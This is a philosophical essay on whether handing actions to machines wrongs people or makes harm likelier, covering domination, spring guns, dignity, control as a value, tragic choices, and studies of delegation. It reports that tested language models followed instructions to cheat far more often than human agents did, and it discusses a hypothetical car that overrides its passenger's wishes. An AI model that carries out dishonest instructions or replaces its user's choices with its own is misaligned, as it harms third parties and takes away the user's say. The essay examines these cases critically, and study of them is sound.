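Risk might mean the chance of harm that the person imposing it believes there is. Suppose Beth loads a revolver with what she reasonably takes to be one bullet, points it at Adam without his knowledge and pulls the trigger. The bullet is a blank. Beth believes there is a one-in-six chance of killing him, but there is no chance. Rowe doesn't see how a belief in Beth's mind could set back anything in Adam's life.

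Risk might also mean an objective chance. Here Rowe imagines that Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and the gun will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because Beth hasn't switched the device on when she builds it, and chance has settled the matter once a ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor knows that ball 13 won't come out. A guardian who also knew this, and who cared only about Adam's interests, wouldn't pay a penny to remove the risk, although she should if the risk itself were harming him.

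The predictor can exist only if something fixes the draw in advance. If the draw were random in the way physicists think radioactive decay is, nobody could know the result beforehand, and a sensible guardian would pay to stop it. So Rowe's argument may not cover every objective chance. Stefansson (2024) also disagrees with Rowe, arguing in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that an objective risk can be a harm if we understand objective probability in the right way.

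Rowe has no doubt that using the device wrongs Adam. The device is an autonomous machine, because Beth doesn't choose whether it fires, but its autonomy doesn't seem to be what makes using it wrong. If Beth threw a twenty-sided die and shot Adam herself on a 13, she would have conscious control over the shot, and Adam would have just as much reason to complain.

### Wrong without harm

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry gives a more general reason to deny that risks are harms. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he distinguishes core interests, such as life, health and dignity, from interests people have only because of the core ones. For example, I have an interest in your not putting me at risk of injury only because I have an interest in not being injured. He thinks only a setback to a core interest is a harm, so a mere chance of injury is not one.

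He still allows that the risk may violate a right, and compares it to a broken promise. If A promises B to do a pirouette at a certain time and doesn't, A has violated B's right, even if B never finds out and loses nothing. But it would be strange to say that A has harmed B.

Placani answers that Perry's own list of core interests includes dignity, and that he reaches his conclusion by assuming that the risk sets back none of those interests. She is right about the assumption, but Perry makes it openly, to separate the risk from any indignity that comes with it. They may not disagree much, since both can say that the mother suffers an indignity when her daughter takes aim, and Perry can add that the indignity, not the chance of death, harms her.

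Bowen's best argument concerns what happens when the injury does occur. Suppose that an electric shock does an amount of harm $h$, and that a person has a probability $p$ of receiving it. If being at risk is a harm in proportion to the odds, it does harm $ph$, and someone who then receives the shock suffers

$$h + ph$$

in total. Let $h$ be 100. A victim who had a 50 per cent chance of the shock suffers 150, and one who had a 25 per cent chance suffers 125, though they received the same shock. Finkelstein's solution is that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so that each suffers 100 altogether. But then the shock itself makes each victim worse off by only

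$$h - ph = (1-p)h$$

This is 50 for the first victim and 75 for the second, so the same shock does more harm to the person who was more likely to escape it. A simpler view is that the victims suffered equal harm, and perhaps that whoever endangered them wronged one more than the other.

The moral reading doesn't require risks to be harms, only that imposing them can wrong people. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to spell it out lead to notorious puzzles. An obvious difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid almost everything.

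### Equal chances, equal complaints

Whatever its outcome, that debate does little to support premise 3, because on most of these accounts the wrong depends on a chance of injury. A pedestrian who dislikes a one-in-a-million chance of injury should dislike it equally from the driverless van and the equally safe van with a driver. Placani's account covers mainly people who mean to injure someone, and the dispatcher doesn't mean to injure anyone with either van. None of these accounts would explain why a machine that carried no chance of injury wronged anybody.

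Oberdiek's account might still distinguish the vans, because vans with equal accident rates can leave pedestrians with different options. A pedestrian can catch a driver's eye and cross in front of her. If he can't tell what the driverless van will do, he may wait on the kerb until it has gone. The driverless van could then match the other van's accident rate only because people keep out of its way, and they would have a real complaint. But its makers could answer the complaint by making the van stop predictably for pedestrians, which would not give anyone more control over it during the trip.

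Some of these philosophers do mention control. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote Aaron James, who thinks people have an interest in avoiding risks, especially ones outside their personal control. But James is concerned with control by the people exposed to the risk, and the pedestrian has no more control over the van when it has a driver. Maheshwari and Nyholm also quote Rahul Kumar's remark that a drunk driver has taken your life in his hands. This suggests that the driver has too much control over other people's lives, which is nearly the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

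### Domination

Maheshwari and Nyholm develop this last idea using Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The master will almost certainly never interfere, but he could, so the slave lives at his mercy. On Pettit's account, a person is free in a choice only if she can choose between the options and no other agent has uncontrolled power to interfere. Someone subject to such power is dominated.

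"Uncontrolled" here means that the people subject to the power don't control how others use it. The master may have perfect conscious control over everything he does. In Pettit's account, he can interfere whenever he likes without having to answer for it.

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people can dominate them in this way. They say that companies in the Arizona case had moved their tests from California to a state with looser rules, and nothing required anyone to consult the residents. The companies decided how safe it would be to walk down the street, and the residents had to accept that decision. Residents can be wronged without an accident, even when one is very unlikely, because a company that runs safe cars today may be free to run worse ones tomorrow.

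Their other main example involves no machine. In March 2020, janitors in San Francisco complained that contractors had not told them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the offices they were sent to clean. A janitor who stayed healthy could still object that her employer alone had decided what danger she would face.

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that domination comes in degrees and covers particular parts of life. An employer who has always set a worker's hours gains a new power over her if he can also decide whether she catches a disease. This is their reply to the objection that employers already dominate their workers and the risk only makes this easier to see. The reply seems fair, and it would apply to a firm that already ran a town's buses and then began testing driverless vans there.

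They also have to deal with everyday risks, such as throwing a frisbee in a park, which exposes strangers to a small risk without asking them. They suggest that this may involve some domination, but that the benefits of allowing frisbee outweigh it. They think the residents of Chandler had a much stronger complaint, which the benefits of the tests did not outweigh. So domination is a reason against imposing a risk, but not always a decisive one.

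Pettit designed the theory for relations between adults, so it doesn't cover everyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a baby or a pet dog must be wrong for some other reason. The same applies to endangering a toddler who crosses the road in front of a driverless van.

### Who dominates when a machine acts

If Pettit's test is what other agents *could* do, the van with a human driver does poorly on it, because the driver could swerve onto the pavement and kill the pedestrian on purpose. Nobody can decide to do that with the driverless van once it has left, so the pedestrian may depend less on anyone's goodwill during the trip.

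The law limits the driver's power, because she would go to prison for running people over. So the comparison depends on whether anyone checks the firm behind the driverless van as effectively. If nobody does, the firm is the one that dominates, because it chooses the software, decides how cautious the van will be, and may be able to change either overnight without telling anybody.

To separate the firm from the machine, suppose the firm goes bankrupt and its vans keep driving and recharging themselves, with nobody able to control or stop them. Pedestrians may be in danger, but it is hard to say who dominates them. They are more like people living below a slope where avalanches happen. An avalanche could kill those people, but nobody would say it makes them unfree, because it has no will for them to depend on. The pedestrians could still complain that the firm dominated them when it released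 machines that nobody would be able to recall. That complaint is about what people did, and were allowed to do without asking, before control was lost.

So if only people can dominate, the complaint about domination gets weaker as human control disappears, which is a bad result for premise 3.

Perhaps a machine could dominate people itself, but on Pettit's account it would have to be an agent that can interfere as it pleases. A delivery van that only follows a route and avoids obstacles doesn't seem to be one. A more capable machine might be, if it formed its own aims, if it could change its mind about how to treat people, and if nobody could keep it in check. If Semler is right that a machine without conscious experiences could act for reasons, such a machine could presumably have the kind of will that domination requires.

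In that case, a benevolent machine would be like the kind master. People could live comfortably under it and almost certainly come to no harm, but still have grounds to object. This helps explain Turing's remark that people would feel humbled by thinking machines even if they could turn them off, and they would have more reason to feel that way if they couldn't. The comparison with the master is probably the best argument that a safe machine can wrong people, or at least leave them in a worse position than they should be in. But the objection is to the machine's power over people, and most machines to which people delegate actions have no will of their own.

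### Consent, appeal and the power to stop

Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that people who bear a risk should take part in decisions about it and be able to challenge it and hold those who impose it accountable. They doubt that money alone would help, since people can still be dominated after they are paid.

Two hypothetical towns have equally safe driverless vans. In the first, the residents voted to allow the vans, an independent inspector hears complaints, and the council can withdraw the vans' licence at the end of any day, but nobody can stop a van mid-trip. In the second, the firm's staff watch every van and can halt it within a second, but the residents had no vote and have nobody to complain to.

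The people of the first town have less reason to feel dominated, although nobody directly controls their vans. The supervisors in the other town have conscious control, or something close to it, but they answer only to the firm. Their stop button may add to the firm's power, because they could block a street by stopping vans in it. The power to stop a machine reduces domination only if the people exposed to the machine have that power or can influence those who do.

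Consent is harder to arrange. Placani quotes the old legal maxim that no injury is done to the willing. Someone who freely agrees to ride in an experimental car has little to complain about if the firm told him the truth, but pedestrians can't easily agree or refuse individually. If each could veto the vans, none could run, and the same rule would probably stop other traffic too. A vote gives everyone a say, but those who lose it haven't consented, so they still need a way to appeal. Consent also doesn't last forever. People who agreed to a machine they could never later stop or contest would be a little like someone who freely chose a master and then found he couldn't leave.

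### Spring guns

A spring gun is an uncontrolled machine much simpler than a van. It is a gun rigged to fire when someone touches a wire or opens a door. English landowners used spring guns against poachers until 1827, when Parliament made it an offence to set a spring gun, mantrap or similar device calculated to kill or seriously injure. Setting the gun was an offence whether or not it ever fired.

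The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After several break-ins at his empty Iowa farmhouse, Edward Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion to hit an intruder's legs. He put up no warning about the gun. Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, and when he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and destroyed much of his lower leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award on the principle that an owner may not do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person.

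A spring gun may be wrong for at least three reasons: it can't tell a burglar from a firefighter, its owner means it to injure someone seriously, and nobody is in control when it fires. Briney's gun had all three faults, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. The table lists cases with different details, and its last column gives what seems the natural verdict on each.

| Case | Distinguishes between intruders | Meant to injure seriously | Someone in control | Wrong? |
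|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briney's shotgun | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owner hides and shoots whoever opens the door | Doesn't try | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device sprays harmless dye at whoever opens the door | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Gun shoots only thieves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gun shoots only when a person there could rightly shoot | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

The dye sprayer is as uncontrolled as Briney's gun but gives people little to object to, while the hidden owner controls his shot and is clearly in the wrong. So a lack of control is neither sufficient nor necessary for wrongdoing. Poor discrimination between thieves and others explains why firefighters and children have a special complaint, but not why a gun that shoots only thieves is wrong. In all the clear cases of wrong, someone means to cause a serious injury without a good enough reason, and protecting old jars isn't a good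 enough reason to destroy someone's leg.

The law mostly fits this explanation. The 1827 Act allowed spring guns set inside a house to protect it between sunset and sunrise, although nobody controlled those either. In Katko's case, the trial judge told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against a trespasser committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life. Both exceptions make most sense if the main question is when an owner may use that much force.

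Some legal authority supports the other side. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man rigged a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a teenager in the face. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument that he should be excused because he might have been entitled to shoot if he had been there. It said that such devices are "without mercy or discretion", whereas someone who is present may realise that deadly force isn't needed.

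The court was right that a person's presence matters, and this is the best reason for valuing conscious control in the spring gun case. But the court's reasons concern people who might get hurt, such as children, firefighters, and thieves whom a person would have spared. They would not apply to the gun in the last row of the table, which is assumed never to fire when a careful person would have held back.

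The device also changes when the wrong occurs. A man who waits behind the door with a shotgun can still relent, so he hasn't yet done the worst thing he intends. Once Briney had set his gun and driven home, he had done everything he was going to do, and any injury depended on someone opening the door. That is a good reason to make setting the gun an offence in itself. That reason doesn't apply to a dispatcher who sends out a driverless van, because she isn't trying to hit anyone.

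### The dignity argument

Some people would still object to the gun that fires only when a person could rightly shoot, and critics of autonomous weapons have explained why most fully. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality. On this view, someone who decides to kill should understand what it is to die and be able to see the other person as more than a target, while a machine only matches sensor readings to a description. Killing people this way would insult their dignity even if the machine picked only lawful targets and killed fewer bystanders than soldiers would.

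In this argument, the fault is the absence of a human decision, so the argument could apply even to a perfectly accurate machine, unlike the arguments about chances of injury. The moral reading requires an argument of this kind.

The main objection is that people killed by soldiers often fare no better. A gunner shelling a map reference twenty kilometres away doesn't see anyone's face, and the people there have no chance to plead with him. A landmine kills without anyone considering the victim. Some soldiers kill at close range, fully aware of what they are doing and with hatred, and it is hard to believe that their victims die with more dignity. On Placani's account, what violates someone's dignity is being made a target without justification, and a sniper can do that as well as a robot.

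Heyns's supporters can reply that shelling and landmines are often undignified too, but that this doesn't excuse killing people in another undignified way. They can also point out that a soldier might show mercy. Most victims never receive it, but while a person is deciding, they at least have someone to appeal to.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the argument from domination. A soldier can show mercy only because he has the power to withhold it, and a prisoner who depends on a soldier's mood is about as dominated as anyone can be. A machine that followed a fixed and lawful rule would neither spare him out of kindness nor shoot him out of spite. Someone who worries about domination might prefer the rule, if the people subject to it had some say in it, while someone who cares about dignity in Heyns's sense would prefer the soldier. Both worries are reasonable, so the lack of a conscious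 decision can be a reason for using a machine as well as a reason against it.

It is also unclear who insults the victim. Bowen raises the objection to Placani that only agents can disrespect anyone. If the weapon isn't an agent, the disrespect must come from the commander who sent it, and she may have thought harder about the target than a frightened soldier would have. The victim can still complain that nobody thought about him as an individual, and this complaint has some merit. A prisoner whose judge sentenced him by running a program could similarly object that no one had considered his case, even if the program always gave the sentence a good judge would have.

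This complaint makes sense because a criminal sentence is a judgement on a particular person, and so, in a way, is a decision to kill him. Driving a delivery van involves no such judgement. If the van hits a pedestrian, nobody has decided that he deserved it, and he hasn't been denied a hearing he should have had. At most, the dignity argument gives a reason to keep people in charge of decisions to kill or punish, but premise 3 covers every action that could do harm, including driving a delivery van.

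## Whether control is worth keeping for its own sake

Someone who hands an action to a machine may lose something even if the machine never endangers anybody. A woman who switches to a self-driving car after fifty years of driving may be safer and still feel that she has given up something good. If she is right, there is a reason not to delegate that has nothing to do with harm, and this may be what some people mean when they call a loss of control bad in itself.

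Nyholm argues for a view like this. He observes that people who write about AI usually treat control as a means to safety, and he asks whether it can also be good as an end. His argument has three steps:

1. Self-control is good in itself, or is part of something that is.
2. Some machines extend the agency of the person or organisation that uses them, so control over those machines is a form of self-control.
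3. Control over those machines can therefore be good in itself, and losing it can be a failure of self-control.

### Self-control

Nyholm draws on several traditions for the first step. The Stoics counted self-control as part of virtue, which they valued for its own sake. Jeremy Waldron treats self-control as an aspect of human dignity. Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment, such as being able to take part in politics, work and own property, among ten capabilities that belong to a good life. Nyholm adds that people admire gymnasts and violinists for their control over their bodies or instruments, not only for the results.

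These are different kinds of control. A person can vote and own a house without steering anything, while the gymnast's control is direct and conscious. Self-control also isn't good in every case. Kant thought it belonged to a person's "inner worth" but was good without qualification only when it came with a good will, and a burglar who stays calm is no better for it. Still, the first step only requires self-control to be good in itself fairly often, which is plausible.

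A bigger difficulty is that valuing self-control doesn't always mean valuing direct control, because people often exercise self-control by giving up direct control. A man who knows that he drinks too much at weddings hands his car keys to his sister when he arrives. By midnight he can't drive even if he wants to, and he has shown more self-control than if he had kept the keys. He could have done the same with a machine, by setting the car not to start until morning.

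### Whether a machine is part of its user

The second step is more doubtful. Nyholm points out that an AI system, unlike a hammer, pursues goals and responds to its surroundings. But if the goals are its user's, we might think of the user as acting through the system. He also cites philosophers who think AI systems can extend people's thinking. They build on an idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up much as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind.

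Pursuing someone's goals can't be enough to make something part of her agency. A chauffeur pursues his passenger's goal of getting to the station, but a passenger who gives him directions isn't exercising self-control. Nyholm could answer that the chauffeur also has goals of his own, while a machine has only the ones people gave it. But a machine can end up with a goal that nobody gave it. One classifier was supposed to recognise wolves and learned to recognise snow instead. The machine's goals are then no longer its user's, and people worry about losing control in just this kind of case.

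The case of Otto's notebook provides a better test. If the notebook is part of his mind, that is because he always has it with him, can consult it at once and trusts what he finds there. A calendar program might pass this test, but the driverless van that nobody can reach fails it. The machines that extend people's agency would then be ones they still have a good deal of control over. Losing control of the van would be more like losing control of a separate object than losing self-control.

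Nyholm compares a person who loses control of an AI system with someone who drinks too much, gets into a car and loses control of it. The comparison fits reckless users. The drunk driver, like the diabetic driver who should not have set out, failed before he lost control of the car. But a sober driver whose brakes give out without warning hasn't failed in self-control. So losing control of a machine seems to be a failure of self-control only when the user was careless earlier, for instance by giving a program access to her email without finding out what it could send.

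Nyholm thinks the agency a machine extends will often belong to a group. He says a military unit shows a virtue if it controls its AI systems and a vice if it doesn't. But an organisation's control over itself can also be control over other people. Suppose a delivery firm's program sets every driver's route and breaks. The firm may control its program admirably while the drivers have little say over their day. Nyholm thinks controlling other people is usually bad in itself, so the same arrangement would be good in itself when described as the firm controlling its program and bad in itself when described as the firm controlling its drivers.

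Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't count against delegation itself, because its conclusion is about which machines to delegate to. Nyholm concludes that the best AI systems would be extensions of their users' agency, and he expects most of them to be programs or robots without a human form.

### Robots that look like people

Nyholm also thinks control can be bad in itself. His clearest case is slavery, in which one person has complete control over another. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks a robot that looks and acts like a human can represent a person. Wanting complete control over such a robot would then represent something deeply wrong, although it wouldn't wrong the robot.

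One of Nyholm's examples is the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in August 2021. Musk said it would be friendly, weak enough for people to overpower and slow enough to outrun. These are sensible precautions, but Nyholm thinks the same wish for control would look worse if the robot were more like Erica, which the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro made to resemble a real woman. Ishiguro has also built a copy of himself. Nyholm suggests that Ishiguro's control over this copy might count as self-control, while many of us would feel very uncomfortable if a stranger had complete control over a copy of us.

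A ventriloquist has complete control over his dummy and nobody minds, so looking human can't be the whole problem. The owner's purpose probably matters more. A man who buys a lifelike robot woman because it can't refuse him expresses an ugly attitude to women, but a therapist who uses a humanlike robot to treat autistic children does not. Nyholm accepts that the therapist's robot may need its human form.

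He calls the general problem a control dilemma, because losing control of a humanlike robot might be unsafe and keeping control of it might be distasteful. He mainly advises against building such robots without a very strong reason. If he is right, having less control can sometimes be better in one respect even though it is more dangerous.

### An order to stop the car

Having direct control can be dangerous too. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and describes four ways in which the car might respond:

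- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under what Yampolskiy calls delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because it believes a workout would do him good.

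Nyholm uses the first car to show that direct control can reduce safety, since other drivers may crash into the car. Yampolskiy draws the much broader conclusion that people can't have both control and safety. He is mainly concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the example even for cars. The second car is much safer than the first and still stops when the passenger asks, except where stopping would be unsafe.

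The fourth car provides a better reason to value control for its own sake. Suppose the gym was the right choice, and the passenger has a good workout and gets home unhurt. He can still complain that it was his journey and the car shouldn't have chosen where he went. Yampolskiy similarly says that losing control to superintelligent machines wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence, but would mean that people were no longer in charge. This seems a real loss, even if everything goes well. But the passenger has lost his say over the destination, which is indirect control, and he could have kept that without touching the wheel.

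### Tragic choices

Having a say can also be a burden. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher calls a choice tragic if it involves a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can resolve, such as a doctor's choice between two patients who both need the only ventilator.

Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing moral conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If a man believes he got married on a Friday, and then finds that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, he drops the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and he goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Likewise, the doctor's obligation to the second patient doesn't disappear when she treats the first, and she may feel guilty for years even though nobody could have made a better decision.

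According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by pretending there is no conflict, by getting someone else to decide, or by deciding themselves and living with the result. Getting someone else to decide shifts the burden to that person. Present-day machines presumably don't feel distress, so delegating to a machine could relieve people of the burden without passing it to anyone else. People would then have to accept that in some cases nobody is responsible for the outcome. Danaher recommends such delegation only to reliable systems that really weigh the competing considerations, and he warns that people who delegate too many moral decisions may get worse at making them.

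He illustrates the burden with the content moderators who look at traumatic material for Facebook so that its users don't have to. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed his paper for Jotwell, suggests that drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage could benefit similarly if machines did the work equally well. But most of the harm to moderators seems to come from the material itself. A firm could use a program to screen the material and still take full responsibility for every decision, so the doctor is a better example.

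One objection is that the doctor could just toss a coin. Danaher thinks this may be fine when the two patients are alike, but a health service dividing its budget between hospitals needs something that can weigh reasons. Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it, because they chose to delegate. Danaher replies that sending a dispute to an arbitrator can be blameless, whatever the arbitrator decides, and that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice anyway. The second reply is convincing, but it makes the machine less necessary, because people could stop blaming doctors who choose carefully, and the machine would then mainly help a doctor who still blamed herself.

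People may also use machines to escape blame they deserve. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering, in which someone obscures their own responsibility by getting a technology to act, so that others don't ask them to answer for it. Managers who had left a hospital short of ventilators would have reason to call the decision about who gets one a tragic choice and let a program make it. Danaher accepts that this could happen. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests social insurance funds to compensate anyone who gets hurt.

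Danaher's answer to another objection is less persuasive. Programming a machine can force people to spell out a trade-off, such as how much to favour younger patients, and this may make the choice harder to bear. He replies that engineers could build a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs the considerations. That would spare managers distress by hiding what they were doing to patients, much like the pretence he considers the least attractive way to cope.

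Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home wants to know what she, as his daughter, should do. If she let a program decide, she would have avoided the question. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, is more hopeful than Sparrow about moral machines, but even a moral machine wouldn't be the man's daughter. Sparrow's point applies less well to an official who allocates hospital beds to a thousand strangers.

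Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even if she never feels guilty and nobody finds out. This gives a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on tragic choices or on anyone's distress. Suppose your daughter and another girl have injured each other in a fight that one of them wrongfully started, and nobody will ever know which. You would still hope, for your daughter's sake, that she didn't start it. So if an official and a program would wrongly refuse people benefits equally often, there is some reason to use the program, because no official would then have wronged anyone. Mainz and colleagues say that other reasons may outweigh this one. Using the program doesn't help the applicant, who gets no money either way and might have wanted an apology.

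### Lost achievement

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can take away people's achievements. On their account, an achievement is greater the more valuable the result is, the more it depends on the person's actions rather than luck, and the more effort or commitment it took. It also tends to count for more if the person chose to do it. A joiner who used to make chairs and now watches a robot make them contributes less to each chair and puts less effort into it, so he can't take the same pride in it, even if the chair is better. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

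Direct control matters to achievement, since someone who sends a drone up a mountain hasn't climbed it. But the engineers who built AlphaGo achieved a great deal without choosing any of its moves. How much people lose also depends on the task and on what they do instead. Hardly anyone misses the achievement of washing sheets by hand, and a joiner who no longer has to make identical chairs might have time to design new ones. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation may make work less meaningful, but argues that their idea of an "achievement gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities.

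### Costs and risks

The loss of an achievement is real, but it isn't a risk. A hiker who takes the cable car to the summit runs a small risk that the cable will break, but missing the climb isn't a risk, because she knows when she buys the ticket that she won't have climbed the mountain.

Suppose that delegating a task brings a benefit $B$ and a certain loss $c$, such as the loss of an achievement or of a say in what happens. If $R$ is the risk, measured as before by probability times severity, the value of delegating is

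$$V = B - c - R$$

If a machine is perfectly safe, $R$ is zero, but $c$ is unchanged and may still be large enough to make delegating a mistake. Engineers can reduce $R$ by building a better machine, but reducing $c$ usually requires people to keep doing the things they care about doing themselves. So if control is valuable for its own sake, giving it up is a loss that comes with delegation, but premise 3 is true only if it is a risk.

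A defender of premise 3 could reply that a certain loss is a harm with a probability of 1, so $R$ could include it. $R$ can be defined that way, but premise 3 would then mean only that people who give up control are certain to lose it, which gives nobody else a reason to worry. The woman who stops driving after fifty years bears that loss herself, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of her new car loses nothing by it. If the car is as safe as she was, she can decide for herself whether she minds losing control.

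## Whether giving up control makes harm more likely

Pedestrians have a large stake in whether a self-driving car is more likely to hit them than its owner was when she drove. Experiments and accident records can test the causal reading, that handing over control tends to make harm more likely or more severe.

An ideal test would change only who controls an action, but real comparisons usually differ in other ways too. People who hand over a task may also give vague instructions, stay on as bored supervisors, or choose a machine that works badly. Any of these can lead to harm, and all are distinct from a lack of conscious control.

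### Getting a machine to cheat

Delegating can change how people behave before the machine has done anything. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) with a game that rewarded lying. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

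The first study had 597 participants in four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and a simple program reported them for the other three. The second group gave the program rules stating which number to report for each roll. The third chose whether it would learn from a set of example reports that was honest, one that was occasionally dishonest, or one in which every report was a six. The fourth set the program's goal on a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

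About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who gave the machine rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples for it and 15 per cent of those who set it a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think that examples and goals let people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she left the details to the program, but she can't pretend she meant anything else if she writes "if the roll is 2, report 6".

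The scoring probably exaggerates the fall in honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been scored as honest about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to what the researchers found. But their main results also held when they looked at the size of the reported numbers, so the scoring can't explain the whole fall.

All three groups that delegated gave up direct control over the reports, but the share of honest people in them ranged from 75 to 15 per cent, so the kind of instruction must explain that difference. Better evidence that delegation itself matters is the drop from 95 per cent among people who reported for themselves to 75 per cent among those who wrote rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. But those two groups also differed in how often they had to decide whether to lie, because people who wrote rules decided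 once and people who reported for themselves decided ten times.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI language models. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and asked for no more of it from machines than from people. A similar experiment on tax evasion found a small difference. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent.

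Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, although they lost money by refusing. The machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die game.

A human agent who refuses, such as a taxi driver who won't speed, is a safeguard that the person delegating doesn't control and may not want. Replacing such people with obedient machines can make harm more likely, and this is probably the strongest result in favour of the causal reading. But the harm is caused by the machine's obedience, which if anything gives the person delegating more control.

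Warnings may also help correct this obedience. When Köbis and colleagues added them to the instructions, an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose newer successors may refuse more or less often.

### Blame and the feeling of control

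Cheating through a machine is more tempting if people can blame the machine. Experiments suggest that people do this less readily than one might expect. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, had people decide how to divide money jointly with either another person or a computer. Those who decided with a computer felt no less responsible or guilty and weren't significantly more selfish.

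Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared the driving and a pedestrian died. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the person. These results suggest that a supervisor who has lost most of the control can still get most of the blame. They don't rule out agency laundering, since a manager hiding a scandal has much more to gain from an excuse than someone playing a game.

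People also seem to feel less in control when a machine does more of the work. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all of this. At higher levels, the computer took over choosing the heading, then entering it, and finally pressing the button, so at the highest level the participant only watched.

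After each set of trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. They also estimated the time between the command and a message showing whether it had worked. Psychologists use such estimates because people usually underestimate the time between a voluntary action and its effect, a tendency called intentional binding. As automation increased, the ratings fell and the time estimates lengthened, though the estimates hardly changed when the real gap was only three-quarters of a second.

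The ratings are easier to interpret than the time estimates. The fully automatic condition had no button press, so participants had to estimate the gap from a light and a sound. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) later used virtual reality to produce an equally large effect when nobody acted intentionally. They think the effect reflects the perception that one event caused another. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, a follow-up to Berberian's experiment, reports that how much control operators feel also depends on how well the machine works.

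Participants who felt less responsible for the manoeuvre had in fact done less of it. Berberian and colleagues didn't test whether people who felt less in control also performed worse, and left that question to later research.

### Watching a machine work

There is better evidence that supervising a machine makes people worse at taking over from it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate, usually watching for faults and stepping in when something goes wrong.

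Both jobs are hard to do well. People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. The operator also has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and she may not know what it has been doing. Bainbridge added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

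Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from a computer, whose share in the decision varied by condition. Then the computer failed, and they had to decide by themselves. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because these participants had been taking in information passively. Participants who had kept a larger role in the decisions lost less of their understanding.

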